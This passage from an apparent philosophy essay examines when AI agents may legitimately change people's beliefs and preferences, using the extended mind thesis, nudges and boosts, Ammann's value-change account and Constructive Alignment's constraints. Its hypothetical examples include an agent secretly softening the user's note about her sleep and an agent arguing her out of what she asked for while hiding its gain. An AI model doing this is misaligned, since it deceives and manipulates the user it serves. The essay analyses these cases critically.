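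A rule based on this right would allow honest evidence, which is hard to justify under the means reading, and forbid some manipulative feeds that the means reading permits. It would still allow Ruth's dim lamps, because she asked for them, and would also allow a headband that stimulated her brain to help her sleep, if she chose it knowing what it did. An employer who fitted either without asking her would need a justification.

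### Otto's notebook

A premise of all these arguments is that lamps, walls and notebooks are outside the person. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some of a person's surroundings can be part of their mind. In their example, Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He wants to see the same exhibition, so he looks up the address in his notebook and goes there.

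We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called the fact to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what a stored memory does for her. Whether the information lies inside the skull seems irrelevant to that role. They don't count every useful object as part of a mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because:

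- it is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant;
- he can get at the information easily;
- he trusts it automatically;
- he consciously accepted the information at some point, and it is there because he did (though they are less sure that this is necessary).

If Clark and Chalmers are right, someone who changed the address in Otto's notebook overnight would have changed one of his beliefs without touching him. They remark at the end of their paper that interfering with a person's environment may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person.

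Levy (2007) develops this remark in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, arguing that interventions in the brain are not especially problematic just because they are internal, and that changing someone's environment can count as intervening in their mind. In his book *Neuroethics*, from the same year, he states an *ethical parity principle* in two forms. In the strong form, altering the external props that people think with is, other things equal, ethically on a par with altering their brains, because the mind extends into the world. In the weak form, which makes no claim about where the mind is, the two are on a par to the extent that the reasons for objecting to brain changes also apply to environmental ones.

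The difference matters when people disagree about whether Otto's notebook is part of him. Suppose someone objects to a memory-erasing drug because it might damage a man's liver, and because it would make him forget promises he wants to keep. Tearing pages out of Otto's notebook can't hurt his liver, but it can make him break his promises. Under the weak principle, only the second objection applies to the notebook. Douglas uses much the same method when he checks whether each objection to the spray also applies to the walls.

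Critics of the strong form mostly attack the premise that the mind extends. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that Clark and Chalmers confuse depending on something with being made of it. Kidneys depend on the heart to pump blood through them, but the heart doesn't filter anything. Likewise, Otto might depend on his notebook to remember things without the notebook being part of his mind. In *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014), Joseph DeMarco and Paul Ford reject the strong form because it relies on the extended mind. They keep a revised version of the weak form, since people's thinking depends on their tools whether or not the mind extends.

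"Other things equal" also sets aside many differences between a notebook and a brain. Otto can copy his notebook and use the copy to find and restore a missing page, which nobody can do with a brain. Other people can also read the notebook, so they might catch a forged entry. These differences usually make tampering with a notebook less serious than tampering with a brain, even if both are parts of Otto's mind.

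The example also poses a problem for Bublitz and Merkel's argument from control. The forged address reaches Otto through his eyes, so by their definition the forger has intervened only indirectly. Otto could in principle question the address, but he trusts the notebook automatically, as he must if it is to work as his memory, so he goes to the wrong street. Perceiving something gives people control over its influence on them only if they are inclined to check it.

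### An agent that keeps someone's notes

Ruth's agent holds her plans, reminders and notes, and unlike Otto's notebook it can rewrite them. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people have always combined their brains with outside resources to form hybrid thinking systems, and that generative AI can become part of these systems. He adds that people will need to get better at judging when to trust it. In *Who Controls Your Thoughts*, an interview in the magazine Nautilus, the neuropsychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones similarly argues that thought extends into things like written to-do lists, so laws that protect free thought should consider them.

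Whether editing this store changes Ruth's surroundings or Ruth herself depends on which part the agent edits. Clark and Chalmers's conditions suggest something like this:

| What the agent edits | How Ruth relates to it | What the edit resembles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The time of a shared meeting | She and her colleagues can all see it | Changing her surroundings |
| A reminder she dictated, to ring her sister on Sundays | She trusts it and no longer keeps the day in mind | Changing what she intends to do |
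| Her note on why she wanted more sleep | She wrote it, and rereads it when her resolve weakens | Changing a memory |
| The agent's own summary of her tastes | She has never read it | Changing a tool that influences what she sees |

Suppose Ruth's note says that after short nights she snapped at her children and nearly crashed the car. While tidying her files, the agent shortens this to "was a bit tired". Ruth rereads it a month later, decides that her sleep was never much of a problem and goes back to staying up late. The result is the same as in option (f), where the agent persuades her that she needs less sleep, but here she has no chance to argue. The means reading still allows the edit if a file counts as part of her surroundings.

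We can condemn this edit without relying on the extended mind thesis. The agent has falsified Ruth's record, and a friend who did that to a paper diary would also have wronged her. The weak parity principle leads to the same conclusion. We would object to erasing the memory because Ruth would unknowingly act on a false picture of her past, and that objection applies equally to editing the note.

The strong principle makes a difference even when no one is deceived. Suppose the company closes its service, gives proper notice and deletes everything that users haven't exported. On an ordinary view, Ruth has lost some useful files. But if she relied on them as Otto does on his notebook, the strong principle implies that the company has also removed part of her memory, and a month's notice may not be enough.

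The strong principle also creates a difficulty that doesn't arise for Otto, who wrote the entries in his notebook himself. An agent writes much of what it stores about Ruth, and it decides which items to show her and how to word them. If all of this were part of her mind, the agent would be altering her mind with every routine update, and a rule against person-shaping would stop it from working. Clark and Chalmers's last condition, that the person once accepted the information, would exclude most of the agent's own summaries. But they had doubts about that condition, partly because people also acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them. Without that condition, an agent could put something into Ruth's mind by writing it in a place she has learned to trust.

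### What is left of the means reading

If Douglas's argument succeeds, nothing about the spray's mental effects makes it worse than the walls, and it doesn't matter in itself whether an AI acts inside or outside a person. A rule against drugging people or stimulating their brains without consent would still stand, because it can rest on their rights over their bodies. But we could no longer infer that an agent did nothing wrong to a person's mind just because it changed only her surroundings. Ivanković's reasons partly support that inference when the person can anticipate the surroundings, others can inspect them, and somebody had to arrange them anyway. Even then, acting on the surroundings may not be the better choice, and John Danaher argues that changing the person is sometimes preferable.

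If the strong parity principle is correct, the rule that the agent must act only on things outside Ruth can stay, but some of her files would count as part of her. Designers would have to find out which files she relies on as Otto relies on his notebook, and the answer would change as she came to trust the agent more. Under the weak principle, they would not need to do this, but for each edit they would have to ask whether they would object to the same change in her memory, and why.

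Both versions support some of the same precautions. An agent can move a meeting and tell Ruth afterwards, but it should change her own words only if she asks. It should also keep its summaries separate from her notes and save earlier versions where she can find them. She might never look at them, since she trusts the agent, so someone else should be able to check them for her.

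## When changing the person is the better help

An agent could take all these precautions and still leave Ruth no better at planning a week or judging a medical claim than before she installed it. Yet much of the help people value most, such as schooling, coaching and psychotherapy, is meant to change them. A principle that AI should avoid such help needs a good justification, and its critics argue that in many cases the reasons favor giving it.

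### Teaching people to read risks

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Nudging and Boosting*, contrast nudges with boosts, which build people's competence to decide. A nudge such as a default can work on people who never notice it, but a boost requires their attention and cooperation. Once they have the skill, they decide whether to use it.

One well-studied boost concerns medical statistics. Suppose that 10% of the patients who walk into a clinic have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Of those with sepsis, 80% have a certain set of symptoms, and so do 10% of those without it. How likely is a patient with the symptoms to have sepsis? It is tempting to say 80%, but Bayes' theorem gives

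(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%.

The chance that a patient with symptoms has sepsis is easier to see by counting people. Of 100 patients, 10 have sepsis, and 8 of them show the symptoms. Of the other 90, 9 show the symptoms. So 8 of the 17 patients with symptoms have sepsis.

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) took less than two hours to teach people to translate percentages into counts like these. Herzog and Hertwig (2025) report in *Boosting* that three months later the trainees still solved such problems as well as they had after the training. Giving people the counts without training helps less. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled studies of this and found that only 24% of people solved problems stated in counts, up from 4% for problems stated in percentages.

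The skill matters because true statements can mislead people who lack it. In 1995 a British safety committee announced that a new type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of thrombosis. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Herzog and Hertwig cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. An agent that only reported the evidence to Ruth, as in option (d), could do similar harm.

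Training Ruth to read risks fails all three readings of the principle, because the trainer acts on her, intends to change her and leaves her different from how she would have been. But the training lets her make up her own mind about screening, whereas an appointment that a health service books by default works whether or not she understands what screening can do for her. The training also equips her to check other people's figures, including her agent's. Changes to surroundings are easier to undo, as argued earlier, but that doesn't count against the training, because a lasting skill frees her from depending on a well-meaning designer.

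Some boosts teach people to rearrange their own surroundings, which Herzog and Hertwig call self-nudging. The app one sec makes users wait a few seconds before opening any app they say they want to use less. After six weeks, users opened those apps 57% less often and reported being more satisfied with their use of social media. An agent could install the same pause for Ruth, but if she learns why it works, she can also apply the idea to the biscuit tin.

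Boosts have limits that defaults mostly lack. They do nothing for people who lack the time or desire to learn, and they may help educated people most. Herzog and Hertwig say very few studies have followed people for long, and few have tested boosts outside the laboratory. They also warn that companies can use education to avoid regulation, as when credit card firms campaign for lessons in personal finance. A social media company could offer its users a course in self-control instead of changing its feed.

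### When understanding has a cost

Bovens (2025), in *The ethics of boost*, doubts that boosts are morally better than nudges. His main example is a graphic about breast cancer screening that presents the figures just as supporters of boosts recommend. It follows 200 women:

| What happens to 15 of the 200 women | Without screening | With screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Die of breast cancer | 4 | 3 |
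| Have treatment and survive | 8 | 12 |
| Have a cancer that never troubles them, and no treatment | 3 | 0 |

Screening saves one of these women and leads to unnecessary treatment for three others. Britain's National Health Service declined to publish the graphic, though its leaflet gives the main figures in words. Bovens suspects the NHS feared that the graphic would put women off screening, which saves about 1,300 lives a year in Britain. If so, he says, a health service might reasonably "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

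That conclusion depends on whose goal the information serves. A health service is accountable for the number of deaths, but Ruth's agent works for Ruth. If she understands the figures and decides that a 1 in 200 chance of being saved is not worth a 3 in 200 chance of needless treatment, she hasn't made a mistake that the agent should prevent. Bovens grants that the choice is hers, so his example gives a personal agent little reason to keep her less informed.

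Bovens's other objection is harder to answer. If Ruth builds her capacities by nudging herself, he sees no reason she could not also build them by letting her husband serve smaller portions, or by voting for a government that nudges everyone. The kitchen is arranged the same way in each case. Bovens concludes that labels such as "nudge" and "boost" are not enough to judge a policy by, and that each policy must be examined in detail. The same is true of "environment-shaping", since Ruth's eleven o'clock lock may be her own project or somebody else's.

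### Danaher's case for changing people from the inside

Boosts work through teaching. In *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*, Danaher defends a more drastic method, internal moral enhancement, which improves moral judgement or behaviour by acting directly on the brain, as a drug that strengthened empathy would. External moral enhancement works by changing something outside the brain. Danaher has in mind smart devices and algorithms, such as a wristband that shocks its wearer when they are about to misbehave, or an app that sends affectionate messages to the user's partner. He assumes both kinds work equally well and asks which a democracy should prefer.

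Danaher's answer depends on political legitimacy, which entitles an institution to coerce people. If all citizens are moral equals, nobody has a natural right to give orders, so institutions that give them need a justification. He thinks good results are only part of that justification, and that citizens and their representatives must also be able to understand decisions and take part in them. If every legislator wore a wristband that shocked them into voting for the morally best law, they could pass excellent laws without understanding why those laws were best.

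Danaher then argues from two premises about how the technologies are likely to develop:

- Internal enhancers are less likely to bypass conscious reasoning. The brain's processes are closely connected, so a legislator with stronger empathy may notice considerations she used to miss, remember them and bring them to the next debate. An algorithm tells people what to do for reasons that even its engineers may be unable to follow, and people who rely on it become complacent and lose practice.
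- Even when an internal enhancer does bypass reasoning, automatic behaviour within a person is better than automation outside her. A legislator who votes from unreflective kindness is still the one acting, and her kindness may deepen her understanding over time. Software that preselects the right vote needs her less and less.

Danaher answers four objections. The first is that a digital assistant could work like a book of moral philosophy, which also makes recommendations. He has no objection to an assistant that gives arguments, but he expects most people to want one that spares them the reasoning. Another suggestion is that governments could simply ban external enhancers. He replies that the technology is already too widespread, that it sometimes does good, and that he is only comparing external enhancers with internal ones.

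The third objection, from the philosopher Nicholas Agar, is that altering people's bodies is riskier than giving them tools. A pharaoh who wants a pyramid built faster could strengthen his workers with drugs and grafted limbs, or he could buy them machines. The machines are safer because nobody has to fit them into a living body. Danaher agrees that altering the body is risky but denies that this settles the matter, since external enhancers carry political risks of their own.

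The last objection uses a thought experiment by Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson. Their "God Machine" monitors everyone's brain and changes the mind of anyone about to commit murder, without the person noticing. The machine is an internal enhancer by Danaher's definition, yet it seems to seriously violate autonomy. Danaher responds that control over an enhancer should stay with the person or close to her, for instance through a switch she can flip.

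That reply is a large concession. If the God Machine is objectionable because someone else controls it, then who controls a change matters more than whether it happens inside or outside the head. The comparison is also uneven, because the drugs are imagined and assumed to succeed, while the apps are real and have faults. The first objection has grown stronger since Danaher wrote, because chatbots now argue at length, and the conversations that reduced conspiracy beliefs did so with evidence. On the other hand, the studies in which people learned less when AI did their practice for them support his worry about outsourcing.

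Both of Danaher's premises favour whatever builds a person's own ability to see and weigh reasons. A good teacher does that without drugs or implants, so the argument supports boosts more strongly than the brain interventions he wants researchers to prioritise.

### School, therapy and people who ask

Kanwal and Tran point out that many institutions already shape what people want and openly accept responsibility for it. Aristotle thought that moral education should train desire through habit, and modern schools try to teach fairness and tolerance. Doctors treat a craving for cigarettes as a product of addiction and decades of exposure, and don't think it has any special claim to be satisfied. In such cases, Kanwal and Tran argue, shaping a preference can protect a person's agency. But anyone who dislikes a preference can call it distorted, so the argument needs some independent sign of distortion,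 such as a false belief or an addiction.

Therapy sometimes helps a person more than changing their surroundings would. Suppose Ruth sleeps badly because she lies in bed dreading the next day. Her agent can dim the lamps and clear her evenings, but she will still lie there dreading the next day. A therapist would work on the dread itself, which is why Ruth would go to one. Software can do some of this work. Herzog and Hertwig cite a meta-analysis that found mental health apps can help people in the general population regulate their emotions, though the evidence is still limited.

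Ruth can say what she wants from a therapist, but students often can't describe what they are asking for. Someone who signs up for a course on jazz because her friends love it does not yet know what there is to love. The philosopher Agnes Callard (2016) calls reasons like hers "proleptic" because they rest on a partial grasp of something she hopes to value fully later. An agent that served only the tastes she could already state would never play her any jazz. Children know even less about what they are being taught to care about, and they usually haven't asked to be taught it.

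So a request is neither always necessary nor, as the case of the late-night scroller who asks for a livelier feed showed, always enough.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI can wrong people by changing their values illegitimately or by preventing them from changing their values legitimately. She bases this on the premises that human values are malleable, that some ways of changing them are acceptable while others are not, and that AI systems increasingly affect how those values change.

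Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how an institution reaches its decisions. A value change is likewise legitimate if it comes about by an acceptable process, whatever the new value is. This avoids a recurring difficulty in the subject, which is that Ruth will judge the new value differently before and after she adopts it. She may still agree at both times that nobody should acquire it by being drugged.

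Ammann compares three people who all come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he learns to appreciate the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley's recommender system serves one jazz video after another until Finley is obsessed. Daniel's change seems fine and Elsa's does not, though they end up with the same taste. Ammann explains the difference by self-determination, which depends on how far the person directs the process and whether she can still slow, stop or redirect it. Finley falls in between because nobody forced the videos on Finley, but Finley didn't set out to love jazz either, and an absorbing feed makes it harder to step back.

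The second wrong, which is easier to overlook, draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value collapse". When people express a value as a number, they attend to what the number covers and stop noticing the rest, including anything that would show them what the number leaves out. A student who cares about grades, for example, may lose sight of curiosity. Ammann expects AI to intensify this because it pursues a stated target harder than people do and can be used in more parts of life. She gives examples of the mechanism but doesn't measure it.

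Ruth's agent could cause such a collapse without trying to persuade her of anything. Suppose she wanted more sleep to be more patient with her children. The agent scores each night by hours slept and arranges every evening to raise the score. After a year, she turns down a late talk with her teenage son because it would lower her average. Or suppose the agent picks her books, holidays and new acquaintances to match the tastes she had when she installed it. She always gets what she likes and never comes across anything that might teach her to like something else. In both cases the agent has acted only on her surroundings, so its conduct is acceptable under the means reading.

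### What the commenters found

Readers of Ammann's posts tested the idea with counterexamples. One commenter starts from a rule much like the means reading, that a value change is illegitimate if something crosses the boundary of the body and rearranges the brain. Under this rule, changes caused by heroin or an iron bar through the skull are illegitimate, but so are changes caused by antidepressants. The commenter then considers requiring that the person take the drug voluntarily, but a patient could do that and, by bad luck, develop schizophrenia. So the person might also have to be able to foresee the change and accept it. The commenter's counterexample to this version is a pill that pays its taker $1 million and makes him 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the next a little less repugnant to him, so he freely takes every one, knowing what it does, and becomes a monster.

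The pill is a problem for Ammann's criterion. The person taking it directs the process and could stop at any time, but with each pill he is less inclined to. To rule this out, the criterion would need to protect a person's inclination to object as well as their power to act on an objection. Software that gradually wears down its users' reluctance raises the same issue.

Another commenter argues that the criterion is too strict. Crossing a rope bridge may be dangerous only for someone who stops halfway, and a person might likewise sensibly choose a change that she cannot interrupt and would still approve of if she knew and understood far more. Ammann takes this objection seriously, but she doubts that anyone can find out what a better-informed self would accept, or that there is only one such self. She would rather miss some good changes than risk much worse ones, and accepts that her standard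 would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful.

Ammann calls her account a starting point and wants to test it next on parenting and education. These are hard cases because a five-year-old doesn't direct her own schooling and can't call it off, yet few people think that teaching her to read wrongs her. One could argue that early education is legitimate because it gives her the means to direct later changes. Self-determination would then be something to build as well as respect.

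A third commenter objects to the starting premise, arguing that nobody wants their deepest values to change at all. On this view, only the more superficial values change legitimately, guided by deeper values about how they should develop. The commenter admits that real people's values are not so neatly sorted.

### Wants about wants

Those guiding values are close to what Franklin and colleagues call meta-preferences. Someone with racist instincts may wish to lose them, and Ruth wishes she cared less about the next episode. Franklin and colleagues treat preferences about *how* one's preferences change as a separate category. Ruth might welcome a taste for early mornings that grew out of her own experience, but resent the same taste if hidden messages had produced it. Franklin and colleagues cite Ben Colburn's (2011) argument that hidden methods violate autonomy because they keep a person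 from understanding why she wants what she wants.

Franklin and colleagues argue that the seemingly simpler test of asking what Ruth would want if she were calm, well informed and had plenty of time to think already assumes a meta-preference for calm reflection. Some people feel most themselves when they are angry or in love, and don't see the calm version as their real self. Franklin and colleagues also caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. For example, if Ruth vaguely thinks she ought to like opera, her agent shouldn't cancel the concerts she loves.

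A deeper problem is that meta-preferences are preferences too, so they can also be shaped. In Franklin and colleagues' model, people's surroundings, abilities and past behaviour all shape what they like, with no exception for their preferences about how they are changed. After a year with a persuasive agent, Ruth may have come to feel that being managed suits her. If her meta-preferences then license the agent's influence, the agent has in effect authorised itself. Appealing to her preferences about her meta-preferences doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could have shaped those as well.

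Designers have a few partial remedies. They could rely on the meta-preferences Ruth had before she met the agent, though that risks the same lock-in as using Bob's initial reward function. They could require approval from every self she might become, but this test of unambiguous desirability tends to permit very little. Or they could treat her views about influence as a delicate state that the agent must gain nothing by changing, while her friends, her reading and her own experience go on changing them. The last remedy seems the most workable because it removes the agent's incentive to corrupt her meta-preferences, even though they, like everyone's, still won't have a pure origin.

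### Five limits on influence

Constructive Alignment, Kanwal and Tran's proposal, tries to say how much an AI may change people and in what way. It tracks five things over time:

- the state of the world, *x*;
- the person's preferences, *θ*, in several layers;
- her beliefs about the world, *b*;
- the AI's action, *a*;
- the interaction design, *m*, meaning how the system presents information, frames options and asks questions.

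The world, the preferences and the beliefs at each moment depend partly on all five variables at the moment before. Carroll and colleagues' model combined beliefs and preferences in one variable, but separating them lets designers treat a corrected mistake differently from a new desire. Separating *a* from *m* helps show who is responsible for a change. If Ruth stays up late because her agent chose a thrilling film, the cause is what the AI learned to do. If she stays up because the next film starts unless she presses a button, the people who designed the screen are responsible. The distinction is less clear when an agent writes its own messages and screens, and Kanwal and Tran expect systems to plan over both.

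The AI tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole period, though it can only estimate that well-being. Five constraints, called meta-preferences, limit how it may do so. Designers adopt these constraints, which may therefore differ from a user's own meta-preferences.

| Constraint | What the AI must limit | What someone would have to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inner coherence | Conflict among her urges, goals, commitments and values | What each layer would have her do, and how far the layers disagree |
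| Reflective endorsement | Her dissatisfaction when she looks back at the end | Which parts of the period she would rather have had otherwise |
| Bounded influence | How far her preferences move from a baseline course | Her preferences with the AI, and what they would have been on the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Growth in the factual errors that shape her preferences | What she believes, and what the evidence supports |
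| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options while the AI is unsure what she wants | How unsure it is, and how much her actions can still affect her future |

Bounded influence can be measured against a baseline other than inaction. For an AI tutor, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the pupil with one taught by a human tutor, which allows the AI to change the pupil a great deal. This is clearly better than the effects reading, which would compare the pupil with an untaught one.

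The formula is less satisfactory. At each step it takes the distance between the person's average expected preferences under the AI and under the baseline, and it adds these distances up:

total influence = Σₜ d(average θₜ with the AI, average θₜ on the baseline) ≤ B

Here B is the AI's budget. Suppose music lessons leave Ruth half a point fonder of Bach on a ten-point scale, and the fondness lasts. Over 40 weeks that uses up 0.5 × 40 = 20 points of the budget. A craze that moves her by 2 points for a single week uses up only 2. So the lessons use ten times as much of the budget as the craze, although most people would think them the better influence. A second limit, on the distance at any one step, is supposed to control the speed of change, but as written it caps how far she may be from the baseline at any time, however slowly she got there. And because the formula compares averages, an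 agent equally likely to make her adore Bach or detest him might register as having no influence.

A familiar weakness of reflective endorsement is that Ruth judges the period by the preferences she has at the end of it. Alice's case would pass the same test, because her assistant made her content to eat badly. The other constraints might still rule it out. If the assistant soothed her by playing down real risks to her health, it made her beliefs less accurate and so violated epistemic integrity.

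Epistemic integrity may be the most useful of the five constraints. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that mistaken folk theories can shape what students want from their education, and that correcting the theories changes what they want. The constraint allows an AI to correct such mistakes and forbids it to make them worse. It also rules out misleading someone with a selection of true statements, because it applies to what the person ends up believing. But it covers only factual error, so it doesn't protect Ruth when an agent talks her out of an ambition without telling her anything false.

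Empowerment under uncertainty has no formula or threshold yet. Kanwal and Tran leave many other choices open, including the tolerances and the ways of measuring distance. They acknowledge that other sets of constraints are possible, and that limiting departures from the course things would take without intervention would also protect addiction and prejudice. They want the requirements to grow with a system's influence, from none for a pocket calculator to possibly all of them for an agent that knows Ruth's diary, friends and fears.

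### Four tests for six ways to help

Few developers could measure all of that today, but four simpler tests appear often in the literature. Did Ruth agree to this kind of influence beforehand? Can she tell that it is happening, and why? Could she go back to how she was? Would she approve of it afterwards? The table applies these tests to the six ways of helping her sleep, assuming she has asked her agent only for help going to bed earlier.

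| What the agent does | Consent | Transparency | Reversibility | Later endorsement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Moves meetings, dims lights | Yes from Ruth; her colleagues were not asked | Yes | Yes, though her body clock may lag | Likely |
| (b) Locks the phone at eleven | Yes, if it tells her first | Yes | Yes, with a tap, though a habit may remain | Likely, partly because she gets used to it |
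| (c) Reorders the feed | Doubtful, since she never mentioned her reading | No, unless it explains the new order | The order, yes; new interests, perhaps not | Likely, whatever the interests are |
| (d) Reports the evidence | Yes | Yes, if it shows its sources | No, she can't unlearn it at will | Likely |
| (e) Trains a habit | Only if she agrees to the training | Yes | Slowly | Likely |
| (f) Argues for less sleep | No, she asked for the opposite | No, if it hides what it gains | Only if she meets better evidence | Likely, if it works |

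A person's later endorsement hardly helps to distinguish the options, because any successful influence tends to produce approval. Regret is more informative, because if Ruth regrets a change even after the agent has had every chance to win her over, something has probably gone wrong.

Reversibility gives the strangest results. It counts against honest evidence, which hardly anyone objects to, but counts little against a reordered feed. Taken literally, it would count against every school. The second half of Ammann's criterion is a better version of the test. Ruth can't go back to not knowing about sleep, but she can read further and change her mind again, and she can stop the habit training any evening. An agent that stopped her from looking further would fail this version, even if it had changed nothing so far.

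Consent and transparency best distinguish (f) from (e), and they also explain what is wrong with (c), which the means reading allows. Neither is enough alone. Ruth could agree to let the agent "optimise her evenings" without knowing what that involves, and a feed could carry a label explaining a purpose she never accepted.

Even option (f) can be the better help, depending on why the agent argues for less sleep. Suppose Ruth feels well on seven hours, and lies awake worrying only because she once read that everyone needs eight. The best help might be to show her that the figure is too simple, and she may then stop wanting the extra hour. An agent with a rule never to question her wants would keep dimming the lights. An agent that questions the figure is informing her if it would have urged her to sleep longer had the evidence pointed that way, and she can check what it tells her. In the original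 case, the agent would argue for less sleep however tired she was.
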